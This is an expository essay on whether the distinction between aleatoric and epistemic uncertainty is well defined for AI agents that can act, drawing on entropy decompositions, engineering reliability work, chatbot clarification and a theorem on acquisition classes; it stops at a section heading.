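# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for agents that can act: is the distinction well defined?

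## The two kinds of uncertainty and what an acting agent adds

Statisticians, engineers and machine-learning researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in their predictions. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the thing they want to predict, and epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so learning more removes only the epistemic kind. According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025), machine-learning papers used the terms occasionally in the early 2010s, and the terms spread after 2016 with Yarin Gal and Alex Kendall's work on neural networks.

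The usual test is reducibility, meaning whether more information could shrink the uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate it by comparing the toss of a fair coin with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Somebody who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both. A dictionary settles the word's meaning (it means head), but even the best model of the toss gives only a probability. Hüllermeier and Waegeman allow one exception, Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and motion of every particle and could calculate how the coin will land. This exception implies that a toss is unpredictable only to somebody with limited means of observing it.

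People draw the distinction because they expect it to guide action. A system that lacks knowledge should gather more, while a system that faces pure chance should decide on the odds it has. If the system must answer at once, the source of its uncertainty may make no difference, and Bayesian statisticians often give this as a reason to work with a single probability. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the source starts to matter once the system can refuse, delay or look for more data. They borrow an example from weather forecasting. A forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or she may estimate it at 20% from very little data. More records would help her with the 20% estimate but barely at all with the 50% one. Active-learning systems, which choose the examples they will learn from next, already use this idea. As Young (2026) notes in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the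 Reducible Kind*, they send inputs with high epistemic uncertainty for more sampling.

### Splitting one bit

Researchers mostly measure the two parts with a formula based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. If the possible values of an outcome Y have probabilities p, its entropy H(Y) is −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. For example, a fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a certain outcome has zero.

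The formula also needs a latent variable J, an unobserved quantity on which the outcome depends. For a coin toss, J might be which of several possible coins is on the table. For a neural network it is usually the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Then, given whatever data the learner already has,

H(Y) = E[H(Y | J)] + I(Y; J)

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, which is the entropy that would remain in Y after learning J, averaged over the possible values of J weighted by their probabilities. The other term is the epistemic part. It is the mutual information between Y and J, or how much learning J reduces the entropy of Y on average, and researchers often compute it by subtracting the aleatoric part from the total. These definitions are the most widely used, but there are others. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and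 Kasneci, 2025), a paper on uncertainty in chatbots, lists seven schools of thought whose definitions conflict.

Three coins illustrate the formula. The learner gives each coin a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss, so the total uncertainty is one bit for each.

| Coin | What the learner knows | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | The coin is fair | 1 bit | 0 |
| Trick | It has two heads or two tails, equally likely | 0 | 1 bit |
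| Loaded | It lands on one side 90% of the time, and either side may be the favoured one | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

For the fair coin, J has only one possible value, so revealing it removes no entropy. For the trick coin, revealing J makes the toss certain, so the whole bit is epistemic. The loaded coin falls in between. Revealing which side it favours leaves −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits of entropy, whichever side it is, so the other 0.53 bits are epistemic.

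Practice tosses of the loaded coin reduce epistemic uncertainty on average and leave aleatoric uncertainty unchanged. If the coin lands heads once, the learner's belief that it favours heads rises from 50% to 90%, and the chance of heads on the next toss becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. The entropy of that next toss is 0.68 bits, of which 0.47 are aleatoric as before and only 0.21 epistemic. If it lands tails, the learner's belief returns to 50% and the entropy to one bit. A single observation can therefore raise the epistemic part, though over many tosses it shrinks towards zero. Practice tosses of the fair coin don't reduce its uncertainty, because all of it is aleatoric.

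A single probability cannot represent this difference. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin that the learner knows to be fair with a coin of completely unknown bias, where every chance of heads from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. The predicted probability of heads is one half for both coins. Under the formula, the coin of unknown bias has about 0.72 bits of aleatoric and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. The epistemic part is the smaller one, even though the learner knows nothing about the bias, because most of the possible biases would leave the toss fairly unpredictable even if the learner knew them.

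The split also depends on the choice of J. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), gives an awkward case. A deployed large language model (LLM) has one fixed set of weights. If a researcher takes the weights as J and treats that set as certain, the mutual information is zero, and all of the model's uncertainty counts as aleatoric, including uncertainty about facts it never learned.

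### Two meanings of "more information"

The reducibility test doesn't specify what sort of information counts. Suppose a hospital uses a model that estimates, from age and temperature, whether a patient has pneumonia. The hospital could add thousands of past patients to the training data. This would improve the model's estimate of how often people of a given age and temperature have pneumonia, but it would still give the same estimate for two such people, one ill and one well. Alternatively, a doctor could order a chest X-ray for the current patient. The X-ray wouldn't improve the model's estimates for other patients, but it may be enough to tell whether this patient has pneumonia.

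Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with a diagram of two groups that overlap along one measurement. In the overlap, a learner cannot determine which group a new case belongs to, however much more training data it gets. Adding a second measurement separates the groups and removes this aleatoric uncertainty. But a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data, so its epistemic uncertainty tends to rise. *JUCAL (2026)*, a paper on calibrating classifiers, gives the rule of thumb that more samples reduce epistemic uncertainty and more features per sample reduce aleatoric uncertainty. The rule holds on average, but an added feature can make the outcome less predictable for particular subgroups. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition*, by Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues (2025), applies the rule to data collection. A developer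 uses the estimated split between the two uncertainties to decide whether to acquire more cases or another kind of data about each case.

This fits poorly with the standard definition of aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible. That definition works if "more information" means only more training data of the same sort. Young argues more generally that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on the acquisition class, the set of ways a learner can get further observations.

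Language models make the distinction even less clear, because text in the prompt can either teach the model or serve as evidence. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models (2026)*, a survey, lists both extra training examples and examples in the prompt as ways to reduce epistemic uncertainty, and states that neither could raise the accuracy of predicting a fair coin flip above 50%. Kirchhof and colleagues distinguish the two by purpose. Active learning improves the model across many inputs, while what they call interactive learning gathers information only to answer the current user better. In their example, a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, which has no single answer until the user names a country. Knowing every release date would not help the model, because only the user knows which country they mean. They cite an earlier study that found ambiguities of this kind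 in 56% of the test questions in a large set of real Google queries.

### What an agent can do about its doubt

A classifier predicts from the inputs it receives, whereas a tool-using agent, here usually a language model connected to software, can act to change what it has to work with. In *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) describe such an agent as a loop in which the agent takes an action, it receives an observation, and the state of its surroundings updates. A flight-booking agent, for instance, asks the customer for an ID, calls a function to read the booking database, thinks about what to do next, asks whether a layover is acceptable, and eventually buys a ticket. It has the full record of the conversation but sees the database only through its tools. Early on it may be very unsure what to book, and each question or query can reduce that uncertainty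 before it buys a ticket.

Actions that gather information differ from actions that alter something. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, uses this distinction to sort the 541 tools in its 42 simulated work environments. Of the tools, 246 only look things up, 119 only check that some condition holds, and 176 change the environment, for example by sending an email or deleting a file.

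An agent betting on the next toss of the loaded coin can look for records of the coin, toss it a few times first, or ask the owner which side it favours. These actions can reduce the 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty but not the 0.47 bits of aleatoric uncertainty, which fits the labels. But if the rules allow late bets, the agent can also wait until the coin has landed. If nobody forbids it, the agent can place the coin heads up instead of tossing it. Either action removes the whole bit of uncertainty, and would do the same for the fair coin, whose uncertainty the formula counts as purely aleatoric.

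### Reasons for handing over a decision

Deferral means handing a decision to a person or another system instead of acting. It differs from clarification, where the agent asks the user what they meant and then continues the task itself. Designers want good rules for both because an agent's mistakes can be hard to undo. Liu and colleagues describe agents told to cancel an outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Leading models cancelled first, then found that no suitable alternative existed, leaving the traveller without a flight. Chance had little to do with this, since checking the available seats first would have exposed the problem.

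The usual reasons for an agent to defer are that the instruction may be ambiguous, the agent may lack knowledge it needs, or there may be inherent outcome risk. Inherent outcome risk is the chance of a bad result that supposedly remains when the instruction is clear and the agent knows all it could know.

The literature on agents offers fairly concrete guidance on ambiguity and missing knowledge. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) give the example of a payroll agent whose user says "give Sarah a bonus". The agent does not know which Sarah, how much or why, and it should ask for exactly those items. When an agent cannot confirm a fact, such as whether its last action went through, they recommend one limited check, followed by a handover to a person if the check does not settle the matter.

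This literature offers much less support for inherent outcome risk. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian add another trigger for pausing, an "authority gap", which occurs when the next step would create a binding commitment or a high-impact change that the user has not explicitly approved. But this trigger concerns permission, since a large bank transfer may need a signature even when its result is entirely predictable. Two of Liu and colleagues' eight situations for holding back, "high stakes" and "emergent risk", are closer to inherent outcome risk, though high stakes alone do not make an outcome a matter of chance.

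The better argument for treating inherent outcome risk as a reason of its own comes from the definitions. If nothing can remove some part of the uncertainty, the agent cannot resolve it by asking or checking. It can only accept the odds or pass the decision to someone with the authority to accept them. A designer who believes this will want a type-based deferral rule, which chooses between acting, asking, checking and deferring by whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. Lin and colleagues argue along these lines that the two kinds call for different actions, with clarification for an ambiguous request and retrieval or deferral for a missing fact.

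They define aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible noise or ambiguity in the task and classify the ambiguous request as aleatoric, yet they recommend asking the user a question, which reduces the uncertainty. They say noise from unreliable tools is also aleatoric from the agent's point of view when it reads a doubtful search result, but the agent can often reduce this noise by repeating the query or trying another source.

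The same problem arises in the cases that look most like pure chance. Suppose a traveller asks a booking agent for the cheapest ticket to Oslo tomorrow, and that ticket has a 35-minute connection that one passenger in ten misses. The instruction is clear. The agent has read the airline's records, and no database contains tomorrow's delays. If the agent must buy this ticket now, it can't reduce the 10% risk. With the same records, an agent that can hold the fare until morning can first check whether the incoming plane is on time, and one that can spend another forty euros can book a later connection and avoid most of the risk.

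Inherent outcome risk might be a fixed feature of the situation that any competent agent ought to recognise. Or it might be the risk that remains after a particular agent has used its options as well as it can within its budget, meaning the time, money, computation and number of queries it may use before it must decide. If it is fixed, a designer can write "defer when the risk is inherent" once. If it depends on the agent's options and budget, agents following the same instruction will hand decisions to people merely because nobody gave them the right tool or another hour, and the designer will have to revisit the instruction every time the tools change.

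## Arguments that the label depends on the modeller

Before AI agents, structural engineers asked whether irreducible uncertainty about bridges and buildings is a fixed feature of the situation. Michael Faber raised the question in a 2003 conference paper, *Uncertainty Modeling and Probabilities in Engineering Decision Analysis*, and again in *On the Treatment of Uncertainties and Probabilities in Engineering Decision Analysis* (2005). He pointed out that an uncertainty can change between aleatoric and epistemic with the scale of the model and with time.

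A concrete beam shows how the label can depend on both timing and the scale of the model. Before workers cast the beam, its strength depends on future mixing and weather, so an engineer will probably treat it as a matter of chance. Once the beam has hardened, its strength is fixed but unknown, and drilling out a sample would reveal a good deal about it. A model that gives the whole beam one average strength treats variation along its length as random scatter. If the engineer instead divides the beam into short pieces in the model, she could measure the strength of each piece.

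*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) defines both kinds of uncertainty by what the modeller foresees, without referring to chance. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory (engineers' usual word for aleatoric) if the modeller foresees no such possibility.

Kirchhof and colleagues report an argument about an investigator who gathers information in steps. In this argument, her uncertainty counts as epistemic while she keeps collecting information and becomes aleatory when she decides to stop. If she later thinks of something else to check, "the character of the aleatory uncertainty 'transforms' into epistemic uncertainty".

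Suppose an engineer needs the average strength of the concrete in an old bridge. Based on records of similar bridges, her estimate has a standard deviation of 4 megapascals (MPa, a unit of strength), and individual samples vary around the bridge's average with the same standard deviation. If the errors are normally distributed, testing n samples reduces the standard deviation of her estimate to 4/√(n + 1) MPa. She can afford three samples, which reduce it to 2 MPa, and she treats the remaining uncertainty as aleatoric. A colleague who could afford fifteen would reduce it to 1 MPa, so he would regard three quarters of her remaining variance (the square of the standard deviation) as epistemic, although both are assessing the same bridge.

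Later writers have drawn the general conclusion that the label depends on the modeller. In his lecture slides, Chabridon (2020) presents it as more the analyst's choice than a fact of nature. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026), a paper on statistical modelling, describes the distinction as "a modeling decision about where to stop refining, not a property of the world".

### Why the engineers kept the labels

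Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still thought it useful to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty within a model, because doing so makes clear which uncertainties somebody could reduce. The distinction can affect a lot of work. In earthquake-hazard studies, an expert committee had told analysts to keep the two kinds strictly apart. *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a review of the committee's advice, predicted that handling uncertainty would take much or most of the effort in such a study.

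They gave more weight to another reason, which is that epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on each other. Suppose that two cables hold up a platform, that either could carry it alone, and that each has a 10% chance of snapping in a severe storm. If the 10% reflects differences between individual cables, the chance that both snap is 1%. But suppose the two cables come from the same batch. Five batches in six are sound, and their cables snap 2% of the time, while cables from a bad batch snap half the time. Each cable still has a 10% chance of snapping (5/6 × 2% + 1/6 × 50%), but the chance that both snap is now about 4.2% (5/6 × 0.04% + 1/6 × 25%). An engineer who ignored the unknown quality of the shared batch and treated the two failures as independent would underestimate the risk of collapse by a factor of about four.

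The same mistake can make a structure look too dangerous over time. A bridge with an independent 1% chance of failing each year has about a 40% chance of failing within fifty years. Suppose instead that one bridge in ten has a hidden flaw that gives it a 10% chance of failing each year, while the others never fail. An engineer who can't tell whether her bridge is flawed still puts the first-year risk at 1%, but her fifty-year risk is just under 10%, because only the flawed bridges can fail.

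So the choice of label can lead to a right or a wrong answer, which is odd for something that is supposed to be the modeller's decision. But the benefit of choosing the right label doesn't really come from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition. If nobody can test the batch, the modeller sees no possibility of reducing the uncertainty, so the definition makes it aleatory, even though the two cables still share a batch. The probability of collapse depends on whether one unknown quantity affects several events, and the engineer has to model this correctly whatever label she uses.

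### Changing what the learner measures or assumes

In machine learning, Hüllermeier and Waegeman similarly conclude that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the setting. They base this on a diagram in which two overlapping groups separate once the learner has a second measurement. The setting consists of the inputs the learner sees, the outcomes it predicts, the candidate rules it may choose from, and the probability distribution that generates the cases. Changing the setting can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, or the reverse.

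Suppose a machine sorts lemons from limes by weight alone, and half of all 80-gram fruits are lemons. Its uncertainty about an 80-gram fruit is one bit, all of it aleatoric, since weighing more fruits wouldn't reduce it. Then the owner adds a colour sensor. If every lemon is yellower than every lime, no aleatoric uncertainty remains. But the machine hasn't yet learned where on the colour scale the limes end, so it may still have one bit of uncertainty about a greenish-yellow 80-gram fruit whose colour falls between those it has seen. That bit is epistemic, because a few more examples would remove it. In that case, the sensor has changed the type of uncertainty about the fruit but not the amount.

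The choice of candidate rules matters too. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show this with version-space learning, a method for noise-free data in which the learner keeps every candidate rule that fits all the examples so far. Their learner assumes that the positive cases fill a rectangle. If the rectangle's sides must be parallel to the axes, all the remaining rectangles classify two of three new points the same way, with one point inside and the other outside. If the rectangle may also be tilted, the same data leave rectangles that conflict on all three points. The learner with the stronger assumption is more certain, which is an advantage only if the assumption is true.

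One can defend the standard definition by holding the setting fixed. *JUCAL* defines aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the exact probability of every outcome given the inputs. On this definition, adding a feature changes the problem. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) likewise assumes that a task's aleatoric uncertainty does not depend on the chosen model. On this view, the colour sensor left the original task's aleatoric uncertainty unchanged, and the owner switched to an easier task.

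Defining the distinction relative to a fixed task is a consistent defence, and it works well for a machine whose sensors can't be changed. It works less well for an agent that chooses its own measurements, because that agent is also choosing its task, and a definition that takes the task as given can't help it choose.

### Where uncertainty comes from and whether anyone can reduce it

People often say that aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data and epistemic uncertainty from the model. In *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, a survey of software that writes text, Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023) object that this account confuses where an uncertainty comes from with whether anybody can reduce it. They treat source and reducibility as separate axes, so an uncertainty from either source can be more or less reducible, depending on what the system's builders are able and willing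 to do.

Their example on the data side concerns the people who write training examples. If nobody tells them how long a summary should be, they will write summaries of very different lengths, and a model trained on them will be uncertain how long its own should be. By the usual account this uncertainty is irreducible because it comes from the data, but the project's managers could reduce it by writing better instructions.

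Baan and colleagues also consider uncertainty about a network's parameters, which most people would call reducible. They argue that a practitioner who doesn't represent this uncertainty can't reduce it. This example is weaker, because more training data would narrow down the plausible parameters even if the practitioner didn't keep track of the alternatives and so couldn't see it happening.

Researchers who work with language models do treat the two questions as one. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, discuss a method by Hou and colleagues for detecting ambiguous questions. The method measures how much a model's uncertainty falls when somebody clarifies the question. Hou and colleagues call this quantity aleatoric because the ambiguity lies in the data, but then suggest asking the user to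 clarify, which would reduce the uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out this conflict, which also appears in Lin and colleagues' advice on ambiguous requests. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also find the labels reversed in a second method, which varies the worked examples in a prompt. In that method, the uncertainty that remains whatever examples the model sees is called epistemic, and the uncertainty that better examples would remove is called aleatoric.

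The line between data and model isn't sharp either. Baan and colleagues mention spelling mistakes, which belong to the data but affect a character-level model very differently from a word-level one. Kirchhof and colleagues quote this remark about an unclear boundary as if it were about aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but the original is about data and model. Baan and colleagues make a separate criticism of the aleatoric and epistemic labels, which is that they mix up the source of uncertainty with its reducibility.

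### Rival definitions of the same words

The disagreements so far have arisen because somebody changed the budget, the sensors or the instructions. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that disagreement can arise even when all of these stay fixed. Their table lists seven schools of thought, some of which give opposite answers about the same prediction.

Their example is in effect the trick coin. Suppose a learner began with every possible bias open and has narrowed them down to two heads or two tails. One school measures epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining possibilities disagree. The entropy formula does this and gives the maximum of one bit. Another school measures it by how many possibilities remain. Only two remain out of a continuum, so epistemic uncertainty is close to zero by this measure. A third school measures how far a case lies from the training data, so its answer depends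 on how many similar cases the learner has seen.

The schools also disagree about aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose a learner fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. Even with unlimited data, the best straight line will be wrong in places. Some researchers count this error as aleatoric, because no amount of data will remove it as long as the learner uses only straight lines. Others say that the learner could try a curve, so the error is reducible and only the noise around the true curve is aleatoric. Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as whatever is left after subtracting the aleatoric part, so this choice also changes how much uncertainty they call epistemic. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that somebody who classifies the error as aleatoric may never try the curve.

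Hüllermeier and Waegeman give "statistical" as another name for aleatoric uncertainty and "systematic" as another name for epistemic uncertainty. This can puzzle physicists, who routinely reduce statistical uncertainty by collecting more data. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, attributes the apparent paradox to a difference in point of view. A physicist's "model" is usually the physical theory together with a simulation of the detector, while in machine learning the word usually means the trained network.

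### The middle of a conversation

Kirchhof and colleagues' main argument is about chatbots. Let x_t be the full text of a conversation up to turn t, and let Y be the correct answer to the user's question. For simplicity, they assume that the question stays the same, so the true distribution of answers doesn't change during the conversation.

Suppose a resident asks a city's chatbot when the library closes. The city has two branches, one that closes at six and one that closes at eight, and residents ask about each equally often. The chatbot knows both closing times, but given the text so far, it has one bit of uncertainty about the answer.

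There is a good argument that this bit is aleatoric, because no amount of training would let the chatbot tell from the message alone which branch the resident means. If the chatbot asks her and she replies, the conversation moves to a new point, x_{t+1}, where the uncertainty is lower, but the uncertainty at x_t has not gone down. On this view, Kirchhof and colleagues write, the reduction is a "paradoxical illusion".

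There is an equally good argument that the bit is epistemic. The chatbot can ask which branch the resident means, and her reply would settle the answer, so the bit passes the reducibility test even before the chatbot asks. Other tools would work as well as a question, such as a lookup of the branch she visited last time.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's sequential argument was about engineering, and Kirchhof and colleagues explain in a footnote why they moved it to a chatbot. When an engineer or a statistician adds a column to a table, the set of possible inputs changes, so a defender of the distinction can reply that the task has changed and that the label may therefore change too. In a chat, the input is always a string of text, and each turn changes the particular string but not the set of possible strings.

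This rules out one reply but leaves another, which is that the split depends on the choice of J in the entropy formula. If J is the chatbot's weights, finding out J removes no uncertainty, since every plausible set of weights gives both closing times correctly, and the whole bit is aleatoric. If J is instead the resident's reply to "which branch?", finding out J removes all of it, and the whole bit is epistemic. Both calculations are correct for the same message at the same moment. They don't contradict each other, because they differ in what counts as learning more.

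Kirchhof and colleagues also apply the engineers' stopping rule to the chat. The uncertainty is epistemic until the chatbot decides to stop asking questions, then aleatoric, then epistemic again if the chatbot thinks of a new question. Like Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, they conclude that the label is a subjective choice, which modellers use to communicate which uncertainties they are trying to reduce.

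If uncertainty becomes aleatoric because the agent has decided to stop asking, the label cannot help the agent decide when to stop, which is one of the uses designers want it for. A deferral rule might tell the agent to keep asking while its uncertainty is epistemic and to hand over the decision once it is aleatoric, but the agent would have to decide whether to stop asking before it could apply the rule.

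The authors present and accept the counter-position that the terms are still important in training, above all in active learning. They also think the words convey the rough intention behind a method, and they ask researchers who use them to state which definition they mean and what they want the estimate for. Active learning is a natural exception because everyone involved already agrees that learning more means getting more labelled examples, whereas there is no such agreement in a conversation.

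### Relative or meaningless

A term can be relative and still be exact. Oslo is north of Rome and south of Tromsø, but "north" has a definite meaning in both cases. Most of the arguments above show that the label is relative in this way. The type of uncertainty depends on the drilling budget in the bridge example, on the sensors in the fruit example, and on whether the chatbot may ask a question in the library example. Once somebody specifies these things, the type of uncertainty is definite.

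Nguyen-Hien and colleagues build on this by defining epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that available experiments could reduce. An experiment here can be a clarifying question, a retrieved document or a different set of worked examples in the prompt. They call the remainder effective aleatoric uncertainty, which equals the total entropy minus the mutual information between the answer and the results of the experiments. For the library question, this is 1 − 1 = 0 bits if the chatbot may ask which branch, and 1 − 0 = 1 bit if it may not. The number is exact, but it depends on which experiments are available.

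Engineers take much the same view. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, a 2026 paper, keeps the distinction and follows Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen in stressing that analysts must be very clear about their assumptions. Its example is wind load on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from historical records, so those estimates are epistemically uncertain and improve as the records grow.

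Two people can agree on everything about the trick coin and still disagree about its epistemic uncertainty, with one giving it as one bit and the other as nearly zero. They disagree because they are using "epistemic" for different quantities. Each quantity is well defined, so the remedy is to name the one they mean. Baan and colleagues show a similar ambiguity, in which people use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to describe both the source of an uncertainty and whether it can be reduced.

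None of these arguments shows that the distinction is meaningless, because none gives a case in which the model, the options and the quantity are all fixed and it is still undetermined whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. The conversation argument comes closest, because a user might have left out any number of facts, whereas a table, as Kirchhof and colleagues note, can be missing only a limited number of columns. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues concede that their method requires somebody to guess the sources of uncertainty in advance.

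The distinction does not require a complete list of everything a chatbot could ask, because a designer can define the options without listing them, for example as "up to three questions to this user". Finding the best three questions may be very hard, and the expected benefit of each depends on the chatbot's guess about how the user will reply. Because of these problems of calculation and estimation, an agent may not know how much of its uncertainty it could remove, even though there is a fact about how much it could.

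A more serious limitation is that a label can be exact relative to a model that is wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of someone who estimates a coin's bias from repeated tosses, not knowing that the coin may be swapped halfway through. The calculated epistemic uncertainty will shrink towards zero, which is misleading. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* puts such doubts in a third category, ontological uncertainty, which concerns whether the model's variables and categories are adequate. Splitting the total more carefully into aleatoric and epistemic parts does not reveal it.

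The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty may not always depend on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) accepts that it does in many practical cases, such as the roll of a die, but in fundamental physics the theory itself may contain irreducible chance. The aleatoric label covers both cases, although a richer model would help only in the first.

A label could be well defined and still make no difference to anything. *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications* (Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson, 2012) examines how far the insights of reactor safety studies hold when analysts classify the uncertainties differently. For the two cables, reclassifying the uncertainty makes a difference if the engineer also stops modelling the shared batch, but not if she only changes the label.

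Under Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition, uncertainty is aleatory if the modeller foresees no way to reduce it, so the label depends on which options the modeller knows about. An engineer who has never heard of ultrasound testing therefore faces more aleatory uncertainty than one who has. Suppose the city's chatbot is instructed to pass matters of chance to a person. If it never thinks of asking the resident which branch she means, it will transfer her to the help desk, although it could have resolved the uncertainty by asking her. Inherent outcome risk is defined as the risk that remains when the agent knows all it could know. This definition avoids the problem only if somebody other than the agent decides what it could have known.

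## Proofs that reducibility depends on how information can be gathered

The engineers and chatbot researchers used examples to argue that whether an uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the modeller's options. Young proves a related result about learning from data. It challenges the standard terms more than the examples did, because it shows that two claims researchers routinely accept about epistemic uncertainty contradict each other.

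Researchers commonly explain epistemic uncertainty with a definition and calculate it with a measure, assuming that the two describe the same thing. The definition comes from Kendall and Gal (2017), who in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* describe epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty "which can be explained away given enough data". They inferred that the huge datasets common in computer vision have already removed most of it, but warned that a model with no measure of it can't recognise inputs unlike its training data. The measure is the mutual-information term I(Y; J) of the entropy formula. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) present it for neural networks in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, where J is the network's weights.

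### Acquisition classes

Young defines an acquisition plan as a policy for collecting further observations, which may choose each one based on the earlier ones. An acquisition class is a set of such plans that always includes the plan of collecting nothing.

Take an outcome Y, a latent variable J and the data D that a learner already has. Each plan in a class 𝒜, given a budget of k observations Z₁ to Z_k, leaves some mutual information between J and Y. The epistemic uncertainty that the class cannot remove is the lowest level that any of its plans can reach or approach:

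EU(𝒜) = inf E[I(J; Y | D, Z₁, …, Z_k)]

Here E averages over the possible results of the observations, and "inf" means the lowest level over all plans in 𝒜 and all budgets. Adding plans to 𝒜 can lower EU(𝒜) but never raise it, since the learner can ignore them. The textbook definition tacitly uses a single class of plans, those that draw unlimited further examples in the same way as the training data. By that definition, uncertainty is epistemic if such examples would bring EU(𝒜) to zero.

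### The coin in the drawer

Young's central example has two possible inputs, 0 and 1, and a hidden bit J that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Every training example has input 0, where the label is a fair coin toss unrelated to J. At input 1, the label equals J. The learner must predict the label at input 1.

For example, put a fair coin on a table and the trick coin, which has two heads or two tails, in a drawer. The learner has records of tosses of the table coin and must predict a toss of the drawer coin. The records are independent of which trick coin is in the drawer, so no number of them reduces the learner's one bit of uncertainty, but a single toss of the drawer coin removes it. As before, the entropy formula counts the whole bit as epistemic.

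Young also works through a noisy version, in which the label at input 1 is wrong 10% of the time. This amounts to replacing the trick coin with the loaded coin, which lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. The loaded coin's epistemic uncertainty is 0.53 bits, or 0.368 in nats, the unit Young uses (one bit is about 0.693 nats). With table records, the epistemic term stays at that level for ever.

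Tossing the drawer coin quickly reduces the epistemic term, which is at most 0.6^k nats after k tosses. The 0.6 is 2√(0.1 × 0.9) and measures how similar the two possible coins look in a single toss. It would be 1 for identical coins and 0 if one toss always told them apart. The bound is loose. After one toss it is 0.6 nats, which is more than the epistemic term was before any tosses, and the exact value is about 0.15. After ten tosses the bound is about 0.006 nats and the exact value is about 0.0008.

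Real training data seldom miss the relevant region altogether, and Young shows what happens when they include a little of it. Suppose one record in 10,000 comes from the drawer coin. Enough records then bring the epistemic term arbitrarily close to zero, so the textbook definition holds again. But after 7,800 records at least a quarter of the 0.368 nats remains, and the learner needs about 128,000 records to guarantee the same level as ten tosses of the drawer coin. The contradiction in the theorem is exact only when the overlap is zero, but a tiny overlap is nearly as bad for a learner with limited data.

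### Why the measure and the definition conflict

The theorem states that no classification of uncertainty can satisfy both of these conditions:

- Epistemic uncertainty equals the mutual-information term.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the part that vanishes with more training data.

The proof uses the example of the drawer with the trick coin in it. By the measure, the whole bit of uncertainty is epistemic and the aleatoric part is zero. But more training data never reduce this uncertainty, so by the definition it isn't epistemic, and it must be aleatoric if those are the only two categories.

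The measure classifies some uncertainty as epistemic even though no amount of training data removes it, and the definition classifies some as aleatoric even though one toss removes it. Young concludes that reducibility is a property of an uncertainty paired with an acquisition class, and splits the total into three parts. The aleatoric part is what remains after learning J. Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty is what more of the same data would remove. Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty is what the learner can remove only by getting its data from somewhere else.

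| Coin to predict | What the records contain | Aleatoric | Sample-reducible | Mechanism-reducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Any tosses | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Loaded | Its own tosses | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits | 0 |
| Loaded | Tosses of another, fair coin | 0.47 bits | 0 | 0.53 bits |
| Trick | Tosses of another, fair coin | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

The usual formula gives the same split for both loaded coins, though one learner should collect more records and the other should stop collecting and open the drawer. The value in the mechanism-reducible column also depends on what the richer class contains. If the drawer is locked and the learner can only weigh it, some or all of the 0.53 bits may belong in neither epistemic column. A full account would then need a fourth part for epistemic uncertainty that nothing in the stated class can reduce.

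Confusing the two epistemic parts can waste a lot of effort. Hoarau and colleagues' procedure compares the epistemic and aleatoric estimates to choose between collecting more cases and taking another kind of measurement. They state that it needs a supply of cases similar to the current one. If the supply held only table tosses and the current case were the trick coin, accurate estimates would stay at one bit epistemic and zero aleatoric, and the procedure would keep collecting table tosses until the supply ran out.

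Routine calibration checks would not expose the problem either. A forecast of 50% for the drawer coin is well calibrated, since half of the coins across many such drawers land heads. *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a position paper, makes a similar point about scientific explanations. Scientists often measure stand-ins for the thing they care about, and several mechanisms may fit unlimited data on the stand-ins equally well. A single figure for epistemic uncertainty is then misleading, because more data on the stand-ins or better estimates would not be enough to resolve the uncertainty.

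### What an observation is worth

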